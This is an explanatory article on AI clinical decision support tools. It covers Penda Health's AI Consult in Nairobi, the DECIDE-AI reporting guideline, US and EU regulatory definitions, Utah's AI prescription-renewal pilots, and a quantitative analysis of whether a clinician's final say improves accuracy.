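# AI Decision Support for Clinicians and the Study of Its Use in Live Patient Care

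## What clinical decision support is and how an AI tool reaches patients

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Clinics have long used simple forms of it, such as reminders that follow fixed rules. Newer forms use artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are trained on large amounts of data and can mark a suspicious spot on a scan, estimate a risk or comment on a doctor's notes.

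Joseph Kim recounts one case in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A four-month-old boy came to a clinic in Nairobi, Kenya, with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who saw him, thought he had a cold. (Clinical officers deliver most of Kenya's primary care, after three years of academic training and a supervised internship.) Then a yellow box appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh that can mean a heart defect, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home. This is one clinician's account of a memorable case, and she also says the tool's advice helps her only about half the time.

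The yellow box came from AI Consult, a tool that the clinic network Penda Health built into its electronic medical record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, the record system sends everything typed so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model. The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red means a safety problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can do so without changing the plan. During a later randomized trial of the tool, clinicians did not have to follow its advice and remained responsible for every diagnosis, prescription and referral,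 according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

In the boy's case, the model had only the typed record to work from. Njeri examined him, interpreted the sound and decided on the referral.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary for such tools comes from DECIDE-AI, a guideline on how to report early studies of them. The guideline, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), defines a decision support system as one that supports human decisions with "person specific and situation specific information or recommendations". A textbook doesn't qualify, because it gives the same advice for every patient. The *user* is the person who interacts with the system to inform a decision, usually a clinician, though under the definition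 it can also be a patient.

Vasey and colleagues use "AI system" to mean the algorithm together with its supporting software and hardware. In AI Consult, these include the medical record, the triggers that send off the notes, and the connection to the model. A fault in any of them can spoil good advice or make it arrive too late.

A system's *intended use* is its developers' statement of what it is for. The statement covers the medical condition, the patients, the users, the setting and how the system works, and regulators use it to classify the product. Several products with different intended uses can use the same model. Penda based its instructions to GPT-4o on Kenyan guidelines and the tests its clinics can run. Evidence that Penda's system helps clinical officers in Nairobi would be of little use in judging how well the same model advises cancer specialists in a teaching hospital.

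Decision support is older than machine learning. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added decision trees to its medical record. These are chains of questions and answers that people write in advance, and Penda used them to produce reminders for some common conditions. Within 12 months, adherence to clinical guidelines at Penda rose from the national baseline of 40% to more than 90%, although other quality programmes were running at the same time, so the rise can't all be attributed to the trees. Korom and colleagues report that the rules could not keep up with the variety of cases in primary care. A language model can comment on almost any note, but nobody writes its comments in advance, so nobody can check them all before the tool is used. People therefore have to rely on testing to find problems, some of which they could have found in decision trees by reading the rules.

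### Four stages of testing

An AI tool can pass through four stages of testing on its way into ordinary care. The stages differ mainly in who sees the output and whether it can affect a patient.

*In silico* evaluation takes place on a computer, away from the clinic. Researchers run the system on stored data or written cases and compare its answers with answers they already trust.

In a *silent trial*, also called shadow mode, the system runs on current patients in its intended setting, but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. AI Consult has a shadow mode that sends the notes to the model and logs the reply without showing an alert.

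In *early live evaluation*, a limited number of clinicians see the tool's output and may act on it. Researchers watch for harm, study how people use the tool, and often change it as they learn.

A *large comparative trial* then tests whether care with a settled version of the tool is better than care without it, usually by randomly assigning clinicians or patients to one or the other. Monitoring continues after the trial, as it does for a drug on the market.

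Vasey and colleagues compare this sequence with two older ones. Drug developers run small trials focused on safety and early signs of effect (phases 1 and 2) before testing effectiveness at scale (phase 3). Surgical researchers have the IDEAL framework (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study). In stages 2a and 2b, surgeons refine a new operation, track how fast they improve at it and examine how results vary between operators and between patients.

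| Stage for an AI tool | Can the output affect care? | Nearest drug stage | Nearest IDEAL stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In silico evaluation | No | Preclinical studies | 0 |
| Silent trial | No | None | None |
| Early live evaluation | Yes, at small scale | Phases 1 and 2 | 2a and 2b |
| Large comparative trial | Yes, at large scale | Phase 3 | 3 |

The silent trial has no counterpart in drug testing because a drug acts on the body as soon as someone takes it, while software can process a patient's record without anyone acting on the result. In other ways, decision support is closer to surgery. Its effect depends on how the clinician interprets the advice, much as an operation depends on the surgeon's skill, whereas a pill has the same contents whoever prescribes it. *DECIDE-AI* (2022), a commentary from the IDEAL Collaboration, the group behind the surgical framework, credits Baptiste Vasey,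 the guideline's lead author, with noticing that early clinical research on AI had the same disorderly mix of study designs as early research on operations, and for the same reasons.

In practice people use the stage names loosely. PATH (2025), the global health organization that sponsored the randomized trial of AI Consult, announced it as a "Phase 3" trial in March 2025, while an earlier live study of the same tool was still running. That earlier study was large, covering 39,849 visits by the time it ended on 18 April, but Penda's team spent the study's first month adjusting the tool in response to clinicians' complaints and suggestions, as one would in an early study. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, a systematic review of studies on AI for that eye disease, calls the definition of early live evaluation ambiguous and less settled than the stages for drugs and surgery. Vasey and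 colleagues acknowledge that they found no agreed set of names for the stages.

### DECIDE-AI and the stage that researchers skipped

DECIDE-AI, short for "Developmental and Exploratory Clinical Investigations of Decision support systems driven by Artificial Intelligence", is a checklist of what a published study should report. The BMJ and Nature Medicine published it simultaneously on 18 May 2022. A team centred on the University of Oxford's department of surgery gathered the views of 151 experts from 18 countries, including clinicians, engineers, regulators, hospital managers and patient representatives. Europeans, especially British researchers, were over-represented. The team used a Delphi process, in which participants rate proposals, see how the whole group rated them, and rate again. A panel of 16 then voted on each item, and an item needed 80% of the votes to stay. The checklist does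 not tell researchers how to run a study, and a paper can satisfy every item even if the study it describes is poor.

Besides requiring that a study be early and small, the guideline sets two conditions. The AI must support human intelligence rather than replace it, which excludes systems that issue a diagnosis with no clinician involved. The evaluation must also be live, meaning that the supported decisions affect patients' care. This excludes silent trials and the popular comparisons in which software and doctors read the same stored scans. Njeri's consultation would meet both conditions, since she made the decision and it changed the boy's treatment.

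The first condition was based on a forecast. The steering group believed that, for the foreseeable future, AI would add to clinicians' intelligence in clinical settings rather than replace it. In 2022, the IDEAL Collaboration went further. It predicted that a human clinician would always make the final decision, and it dismissed head-to-head comparisons between doctors and stand-alone AI as irrelevant to clinical research at the time.

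Reporting guidelines already existed, or were in preparation, for laboratory studies of AI and for large trials, but not for the first use on real patients. The authors' concern about that gap grew partly out of a review that some of them had published a year before. That review, *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems* (Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues, 2021), collected 37 studies from 2010 to 2019 that compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without a machine-learning tool. All of the tools worked on medical images. Half of the results tested for statistical significance showed an improvement. But only six studies took place in what the reviewers considered a representative clinical environment, with a typical mix of patients and the usual clinical information available. In those six, 16 of the 20 tested results showed no significant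 difference.

Six studies, mostly of breast imaging, cannot settle whether such tools work, and there may be a real effect even where a result is not statistically significant. But the studies do give a reason to distrust the laboratory figures, because looking for a disease is a different task when very few cases have it. In the median study, 44% of the test cases had the disease, compared with 0.6% (130 of 21,321) in one of the six more realistic studies, which was set in a breast screening programme.

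The review also found that clinicians overrode some of the software's recommendations in 26 of the 27 studies that reported how the software performed alone. The remaining study was unclear. An algorithm's accuracy alone therefore cannot predict the accuracy of the clinician who uses it. Yet only 13 of the 37 studies trained clinicians on the tool before testing them, and only four reported what users thought of it. Medical AI researchers had mostly not studied human factors, meaning how people, tools and workplaces affect one another's performance, although the aviation and energy industries do so routinely.

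Going straight from the laboratory to a large trial has its own risks. Flaws in a system, especially in how it presents information, tend to show up in the first few real cases, and they are hard to fix once a large trial has begun. Clinicians also need time to learn how to use a new tool and when to trust it. The IDEAL Collaboration points out that if the trial starts before they have learned this, the comparison is biased against the tool. Patients face a more direct danger when they differ from the people in the training data, because even small differences can change how well an algorithm performs.

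Penda's staff tested AI Consult extensively before release, but they discovered a problem of this sort only when they sat with clinicians during real consultations. Responses slowed when many clinicians used the system at once, so replies arrived too late to be useful. Testing the model's medical knowledge would not have exposed the delay. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time under three seconds.

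A missing stage only partly explains the gap between AI tools' promise in the laboratory and their benefit to patients. Vasey and colleagues also list a shortage of money and expertise for turning algorithms into usable tools, and a general tendency to undervalue clinical research. A small early study usually has too few patients and clinicians to show that a tool improves health, which is why the guideline treats a comparison group as optional.

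### How much testing authorized devices have had

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI medical devices it has authorized. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical evidence on every device authorized up to 5 December 2025. They searched the medical literature by device and manufacturer name, took trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary documents, and looked for publications from each registered trial.

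| What the search found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A linked registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of a patient-centred outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

A trial counted as patient-centred only if its main measure concerned survival, serious illness, hospital admission, quality of life, daily functioning or symptoms. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health, and three measured processes such as work efficiency. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

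The law explains much of this. Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, but generally doesn't have to run a new trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues add commercial reasons: investors reward authorization more than proof of benefit, insurers may pay for a device with or without that proof, and the company may have replaced the tested version by the time a long trial ends.

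Abulibdeh and colleagues' figures are probably too low, because some FDA summaries were not available in full, companies may hold studies they never disclosed, and the team did not search systematically for unregistered studies. The team describes 34 studies as "registered prospective trials" but classes four of them as retrospective in the paper's own breakdown. Even if the search missed nine in ten of the devices with evidence on patients' health, the true share of devices with such evidence would be only about 2%. Without a trial, a hospital has no public evidence on whether a device will make its patients better off, although the lack of a trial does not show that the device fails, and the FDA has safety monitoring that outsiders cannot see. The team did not systematically record whether each device assists a clinician or works alone, so it is unclear from their count how many of the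 1,357 devices are decision support systems as DECIDE-AI defines them.

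## Where supporting a decision ends and replacing the clinician begins

There is no agreed test for sorting those 1,357 devices into tools that assist a clinician and tools that work alone. DECIDE-AI classifies systems by their purpose. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing, classifies them by what the software produces. Under US device law, the classification depends on what data the software uses, who receives its advice and whether that person can check it. These definitions serve different purposes, so the same product can be called "support" in a research paper and "autonomous" on a bill.

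### Three official definitions

DECIDE-AI applies to AI that supports human intelligence rather than replacing it, but does not restrict the kind of support. The software can detect a disease, diagnose it, predict its course or recommend a treatment. Vasey and colleagues chose not to tie the guideline's scope to any regulator's categories, partly because rules differ between countries. A weakness of defining support by purpose is that a system designed to advise a doctor still counts as support even if the doctor starts approving everything without reading it.

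*CPT Appendix S*, part of the AMA's Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) billing codes, sorts AI services into three categories, the last of which has three levels. The panel in charge of the codes revised the appendix in May 2026 because companies applying for codes and the people reviewing their applications wanted clearer boundaries, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The panel has now classified 43 codes into these categories.

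| Category | What the software produces | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, without a score, classification or conclusion | Interprets the data and reports on it |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, without an independent conclusion | Uses the measure in managing the patient |
| Autonomous, Level I | A definitive diagnosis or a specific recommendation | Accepts or rejects it |
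| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will take effect unless someone stops it | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that the software starts by itself | Reviews how the software performs and can intervene |

The revision left some ambiguity. For example, assistive software may describe a patient as at "risk for" a disease, but a risk score is classed as augmentative.

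Level I software counts as "autonomous" even though a clinician has to accept or reject its recommendation, because the AMA uses "automatically" only for the algorithm's work in getting from input to output. Software that reaches a conclusion without a clinician's help is autonomous, whatever happens to the conclusion afterwards. DECIDE-AI concerns that later stage. A doctor who weighs a Level I recommendation against what she knows of the patient and then decides is using a decision support system in DECIDE-AI's sense, so an early live study of that software could fall within the guideline.

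US device law draws its line for another purpose, which is to settle what the FDA regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on how it reads that exemption. It replaced a 2022 version on 6 January, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. To escape regulation, software must meet all four of these criteria:

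1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
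4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The data criterion depends on how a measurement reaches the software. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), a heart rate that a nurse takes during a visit generally does not count as a "pattern", but a continuous or nearly continuous stream of readings does.

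The requirement to support a professional comes closest to DECIDE-AI's definition. According to the research training provider CITI Program, the FDA takes this to mean that software may inform or influence a clinician's judgement but not replace or direct it. Drug interaction alerts and lists of treatment options usually qualify, but a single recommendation does not, because the FDA expects the software to offer alternatives. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that critics complained this forced developers to invent choices where medical guidelines pointed to one best option. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. The product is still legally a device, so the agency could reverse this policy and enforce the rules.

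The FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. In 2022 it held that software for time-critical decisions did not meet the requirement to support a professional. The 2026 guidance no longer gives that reason, according to the National Law Review. Such software is still a regulated device, as the law firm AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains. The FDA's concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A clinician in a hurry may have no chance to review the basis for a recommendation, even if it is on her screen. For the same reason, the agency wants developers to put the details that matter for the decision first and avoid overloading the reader, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

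These criteria separate regulated from unregulated software, not autonomous software from decision support. A program that marks possible tumours on a mammogram fails the first criterion, no matter how much the radiologist decides for herself. Software that advises patients also fails, because the exemption covers only advice to health professionals. Under DECIDE-AI, however, a patient can be the user.

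The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies the same human oversight rules to high-risk AI whether it supports a decision or acts by itself. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a clinician to approve each output, so a system that acts by itself could in principle comply if a competent person can step in. An advisory system could fail to comply if its users have no way of telling when its advice is wrong.

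The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply to most medical AI. They cover high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an independent assessment under EU device law. Most diagnostic and treatment software needs this assessment. The Act as adopted applies the duties to these products from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028. On either timetable, a developer running a trial of such a device in December 2026 does not yet have to meet them.

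### Four questions behind the label

The words "support" and "autonomous" run together at least four matters that can vary independently:

- Who must act for the software's output to take effect?
- What happens if nobody acts?
- Does the user have the time and the information to disagree?
- Which cases does the user see at all?

Official definitions mostly deal with who must act, but what happens when no one acts determines which of the software's errors take effect. If a clinician must approve a recommendation, a wrong one does no harm until someone accepts it. If the recommendation goes ahead by default, someone has to notice the mistake in time. Appendix S captures this difference in Levels II and III, but it does not distinguish a doctor who can judge a Level I recommendation from one who can only pass it on.

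The answers can also vary within one product. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, argues for classifying each task a system performs rather than the whole device. He draws on human factors research that divides automation into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A robot that guides the drilling for a dental implant, for instance, may carry out a plan the dentist chose. Shujaat puts the main turning point where a system moves from informing the clinician to carrying out tasks. His six levels are one author's proposal, and nobody has tested them on real systems. Classifying by task is still useful, but his turning point is less useful for software that never touches a patient but selects which cases a clinician will look at.

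### Alerts, alarms and screening

The clinician must acknowledge a red alert in AI Consult, the tool in the Nairobi clinics, but the alert cannot force her to do anything else. If Penda had instead programmed it to cancel a prescription unless she entered it again, the screen might look much the same, but the software's judgement would take effect if she did nothing. She is also well placed to disagree, because the alert comes with a reason, she has examined the patient, and she sees every patient whether or not an alert appears. On all four counts AI Consult is decision support, even though a definite recommendation about treatment might well make it Level I "autonomous" software under Appendix S.

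A sepsis alarm is harder to classify. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs urgent treatment. Suppose software continuously monitors a hospital patient's vital signs and alerts a nurse when they suggest sepsis. The alarm starts no treatment itself, so if nobody responds, the patient gets the care they would have had anyway. That makes it support in DECIDE-AI's sense. But the nurse may have to respond before she can work out why the alarm went off, and the more urgent the situation, the less useful her formal right to disagree is. The Docnotes blog post *Clinical decision support* (2026) lists detection of sepsis from real-time data among the functions that the FDA still regulates. Continuous monitoring would fail the data criterion, and the urgency makes independent review harder.

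The alarm also affects which patients get attention. Staff can still check on a patient who hasn't triggered it, but they may be less inclined to. A study that looks only at responses to alarms would miss this effect.

In breast screening, the software's main job can be to select which scans a second radiologist reads. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial, among others, had AI score the scans first, then sent most of them to one reader and those with the highest scores to two. A radiologist still reads every scan, and no woman is called back on the software's result alone. However, the software's score, rather than a clinician, determines by default whether a particular scan gets a second reader. The first reader can disagree with the AI about what the image shows, but a second radiologist has no chance to disagree about a scan that was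 sent to only one reader.

Software of this kind may also mark suspicious areas for the radiologist, which is ordinary support. The same product can therefore help the radiologist decide whether a scan shows cancer and decide by itself whether the scan needs a second reader. DECIDE-AI's definition comfortably fits the first use. It may or may not cover the second, depending on whether allocating readers counts as a clinical decision or as administration. It is hard to call it administration, since the second reader is there to catch cancers that the first one misses.

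Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease goes further toward replacing the clinician. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a system that lets a primary care clinic screen for this damage without an eye specialist. A staff member photographs the retina, and nobody has to interpret the photograph. The software reports either that the patient should see a specialist or that they should be tested again in a year.

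A positive result leads to an examination by a specialist, who can correct a false alarm. After a negative result, the patient goes home without a specialist seeing the case. The doctor who ordered the test may be formally allowed to reject the result, but few primary care doctors have the training to reread a retinal photograph. The system is therefore outside DECIDE-AI's scope. Under Appendix S, however, it could fall into Level I, alongside software that gives a definite recommendation to an expert who can judge it.

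### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying a system that can take over a doctor's task entirely. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may waive state rules for companies while they test new products. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company Doctronic to use its AI to authorize prescription renewals. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026.

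The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or prescription label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a US electronic prescribing network, then asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If a renewal appears appropriate, it prepares one for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Its list of about 190 drugs still includes some that need care, such as the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

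The doctor's role shrinks over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal after it is sent. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with the cases the system refers to them. Press accounts give other figures. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a report of 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample already in the second phase. Neither version matches the signed agreement, although the state may amend the plan in writing.

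In Phase One, nothing reaches a pharmacy unless a doctor approves it, and by that measure the system is decision support. It was still in Phase One seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. People on both sides of the debate were already describing it in other terms, and each description fits some phase of the pilot. The physician Eric Bressman told Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that "We have crossed a threshold", and compared the arrangement to giving a medical licence to something that is not human. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* presents the pilot as an advance for "autonomous AI", but also quotes a state senator who says that automation will support human judgement and not replace it.

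The confusion had practical consequences. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the programme. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that the state refused the next day because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This was accurate for Phase One, but part of the board's concern was that the AI would later authorize refills without a doctor's oversight.

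From Phase Two, a renewal takes effect without a doctor. A pharmacist still has to dispense the drug, will know that an AI authorized it, and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. This makes the pharmacist the last person who can stop a mistake before the patient gets the drug. But the agreement does not have the pharmacist repeat the AI's interview with the patient, so the pharmacist may have little chance to disagree.

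Even the doctors in Phase One work mainly from the information the AI has collected. If the AI never asks about an important symptom, the doctor may not realize that anything is missing. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record.

A prescription can also carry the name of a doctor who did not make the decision. The agreement protects doctors from certain state disciplinary action when their only role in a renewal is as its "named prescriber" and they have no direct contact with the patient. Someone who looked only at the pharmacy's records could mistake such a renewal for a doctor's decision.

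Utah has since extended the approach from renewals to first prescriptions. In September 2026, Nolla Health launched a pilot in which AI prescribes acne creams and other topical treatments to adults, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor checks them daily, then a weekly sample after that. The AI can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance, which limits its possible errors. Unlike in a renewal, though, it selects a treatment that no doctor has previously chosen for the patient. Sara Gerke, a law professor, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the Nolla system is a medical device that needed FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan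 to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The table applies the three official definitions to all of these cases except Nolla's. The entries are interpretations, since the official bodies have not ruled on most of them. The last column treats AI Consult as if it were sold in the United States.

| Case | Support under DECIDE-AI? | Likely category in Appendix S | Exempt from US device rules? |
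|---|---|---|---|
| Red alert that a clinician must acknowledge | Yes | Autonomous, Level I | Possibly |
| Sepsis alarm based on continuous monitoring | Yes | Augmentative if it gives a score, Level I if it gives a diagnosis | No |
| AI that assigns one or two readers to a mammogram | Yes for the reading, unclear for the assignment | Unclear | No |
| Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease | No | Autonomous, Level I | No |
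| Utah renewals, Phase One | Yes, with the reviewing doctor as user | Autonomous, Level I | Unlikely, because patients use it directly |
| Utah renewals, Phases Two and Three | No, unless the pharmacist counts as the user | Autonomous, Level II or III | Unlikely, for the same reason |

Four of the six rows involve Level I, and they range from an alert that a clinician can dismiss to a diagnosis that no specialist checks.

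### What the study has to test

When nothing happens until a clinician acts, a study should test the software and its user together, since the results depend on both. Vasey and colleagues accordingly treat users as study participants alongside the patients. Appendix S leads to a similar conclusion for new kinds of risk score. If there is no established measure to compare a score with, the AMA wants developers to validate its effect on how clinicians manage patients, which they can't do by testing the algorithm alone.

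When the software's output takes effect by default, its errors will reach patients unless somebody intervenes, so researchers need to know how it performs by itself. Researchers also need to test the safeguard, which for Utah's second phase would mean measuring how often pharmacists stop an unsafe renewal and how long the findings of a doctor's later review take to reach a patient who may already have started the pills.

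Clinicians may have formal authority over a decision but lack the time or information to exercise it. In that case, a study in which they make every final decision can still be, in effect, a test of the software alone. Researchers can check for this by recording what clinicians would have decided without the advice, how long they spend reviewing it, and whether they reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Without such checks, a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret, since the advice could be good or clinicians could be accepting it without examining it.

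In the first five months of Utah's program, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare. In the other 9% they asked for more information, and a second doctor usually considered the request unnecessary. Doctronic, the company involved, also reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, but that is an easier standard to meet than both doctors agreeing. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, judging recommendations the AI had already made. The state has begun an independent review, which would be more informative if its doctors assessed the cases before seeing the AI's answer.

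Phase One gives some idea of what the AI would do alone, because it records the AI's recommendation separately from the doctor's verdict. If the pattern held in Phase Two, about one renewal in eleven would go to the pharmacy before review by a doctor who might have questioned it. But the pattern may not hold. Doctors judged 31% of the AI's referrals to be overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The figures on how often doctors agreed with the AI would then describe an earlier version. They also measure doctors' opinions, not patients' health. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges that about three months into the pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

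When software decides which cases people see, researchers also need to check the cases people don't see. A study of retinal screening needs specialists to examine some of the patients the software cleared, and a mammography study has to count the cancers that appear between screening rounds. Checking a small sample can easily miss rare errors. Suppose Utah's system renewed 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were unsafe. A random 5% sample would have about a 60% chance of including none of the ten, and a 10% sample would miss them all about a third of the time.

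## Whether the clinician's final say makes decisions better

Decision support, like the first phase of Utah's pilot, leaves the final say to a clinician. The argument for this arrangement over replacing the clinician has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Clinicians catch the AI's errors.
2. Clinicians adopt the AI's correct advice when they would otherwise have been wrong.
3. Therefore the clinician and the AI together decide better than either would alone.

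A doctor who catches half of the AI's errors can still leave patients worse off than if the AI's advice were always followed, because she may also overrule it too often when it is right. Whether that happens depends on how often she corrects its errors, how often she overrules its correct advice, and how accurate she and the AI are on their own.

### Two reliance rates and the accuracy of the pair

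Two rates describe how a clinician uses advice. The first, *r*, is how often she adopts the AI's answer when she starts out wrong and the AI is right. The second, *s*, is how often she keeps her own answer when she starts out right and the AI is wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a clinician who accepts all advice has an *r* of 100% and an *s* of zero, while one who ignores all advice has the reverse.

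Let *h* be the clinician's accuracy when working alone and *a* the AI's. Suppose their errors are independent, meaning the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases she finds hard. Suppose also that they never reach the correct answer when both start wrong, and that she never abandons a correct answer when the AI agrees with her. The table gives a worked example with *h* = 0.70, *a* = 0.90, *r* = 0.64 and *s* = 0.60.

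| Who starts out right? | Share of all cases | In the example | Cases that end correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *ah* | 63% | 63% |
| Only the AI | *a*(1 − *h*) | 27% | 27% × 0.64 = 17.28% |
| Only the clinician | (1 − *a*)*h* | 7% | 7% × 0.60 = 4.2% |
| Neither | (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) | 3% | 0% |

Adding up the last column gives the accuracy of the pair:

*ah* + *a*(1 − *h*)*r* + (1 − *a*)*hs*

In the example this comes to about 0.84, which is much better than the 0.70 the clinician scored without the AI but worse than the 0.90 the AI would have scored without her.

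The pair beats the AI only if the clinician rescues more cases than she spoils. She rescues a case when she resists wrong advice, and spoils one when she rejects correct advice. The condition is therefore:

(1 − *a*)*hs* > *a*(1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)

In the example she rescues 4.2% of cases and spoils 9.72%. Dividing both sides by (1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *r*) gives a more convenient form:

*s* / (1 − *r*) > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*h* / (1 − *h*)]

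The right side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the clinician's. The AI's odds are 9 to 1 and the clinician's are 7 to 3, so the ratio is about 3.9, while the left side is only about 1.7. With the same habits, she would improve on an AI whose accuracy was below about 80%. Above that level, her final say lowers accuracy, so this safeguard can help with an early version of a tool but do harm with a later, more accurate one, even if the clinician hasn't changed.

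The pair could do better. If *r* and *s* were both 100%, it would fail only when the clinician and the AI both started out wrong, and its accuracy would be 97%. The maximum is probably lower for real pairs, because some cases are hard for everyone. When the AI is more accurate than the clinician, overlapping errors make it harder for the pair to beat the AI, because the clinician starts out right on fewer of the cases the AI gets wrong.

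### How clinicians use correct and incorrect advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates. They built CORA, a language model system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Each of 46 physicians from 21 countries answered 16 written multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, the physician saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. The study involved no patients.

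The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions (64.3%) where they had been wrong and CORA was right. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions (64.6%) where they had been right and CORA was wrong, though this second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 78%. The argument for support assumes that physicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, and they did each about two-thirds of the time.

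Part of the gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time, because every physician first answered alone and no group reconsidered without CORA. No group got a search engine or a textbook instead of CORA.

With extreme automation bias, as Chanda and colleagues point out, *r* would be high and *s* close to zero. Their physicians were more discriminating than that. However, what they made of CORA's citations had a lot to do with when they gave in:

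| Situation | No passage judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted its answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

It was reasonable for the physicians to give weight to the citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage, compared with 65.8% of the others. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. When CORA was wrong, a passage that appeared to support its answer often accompanied a physician's decision to abandon a correct one.

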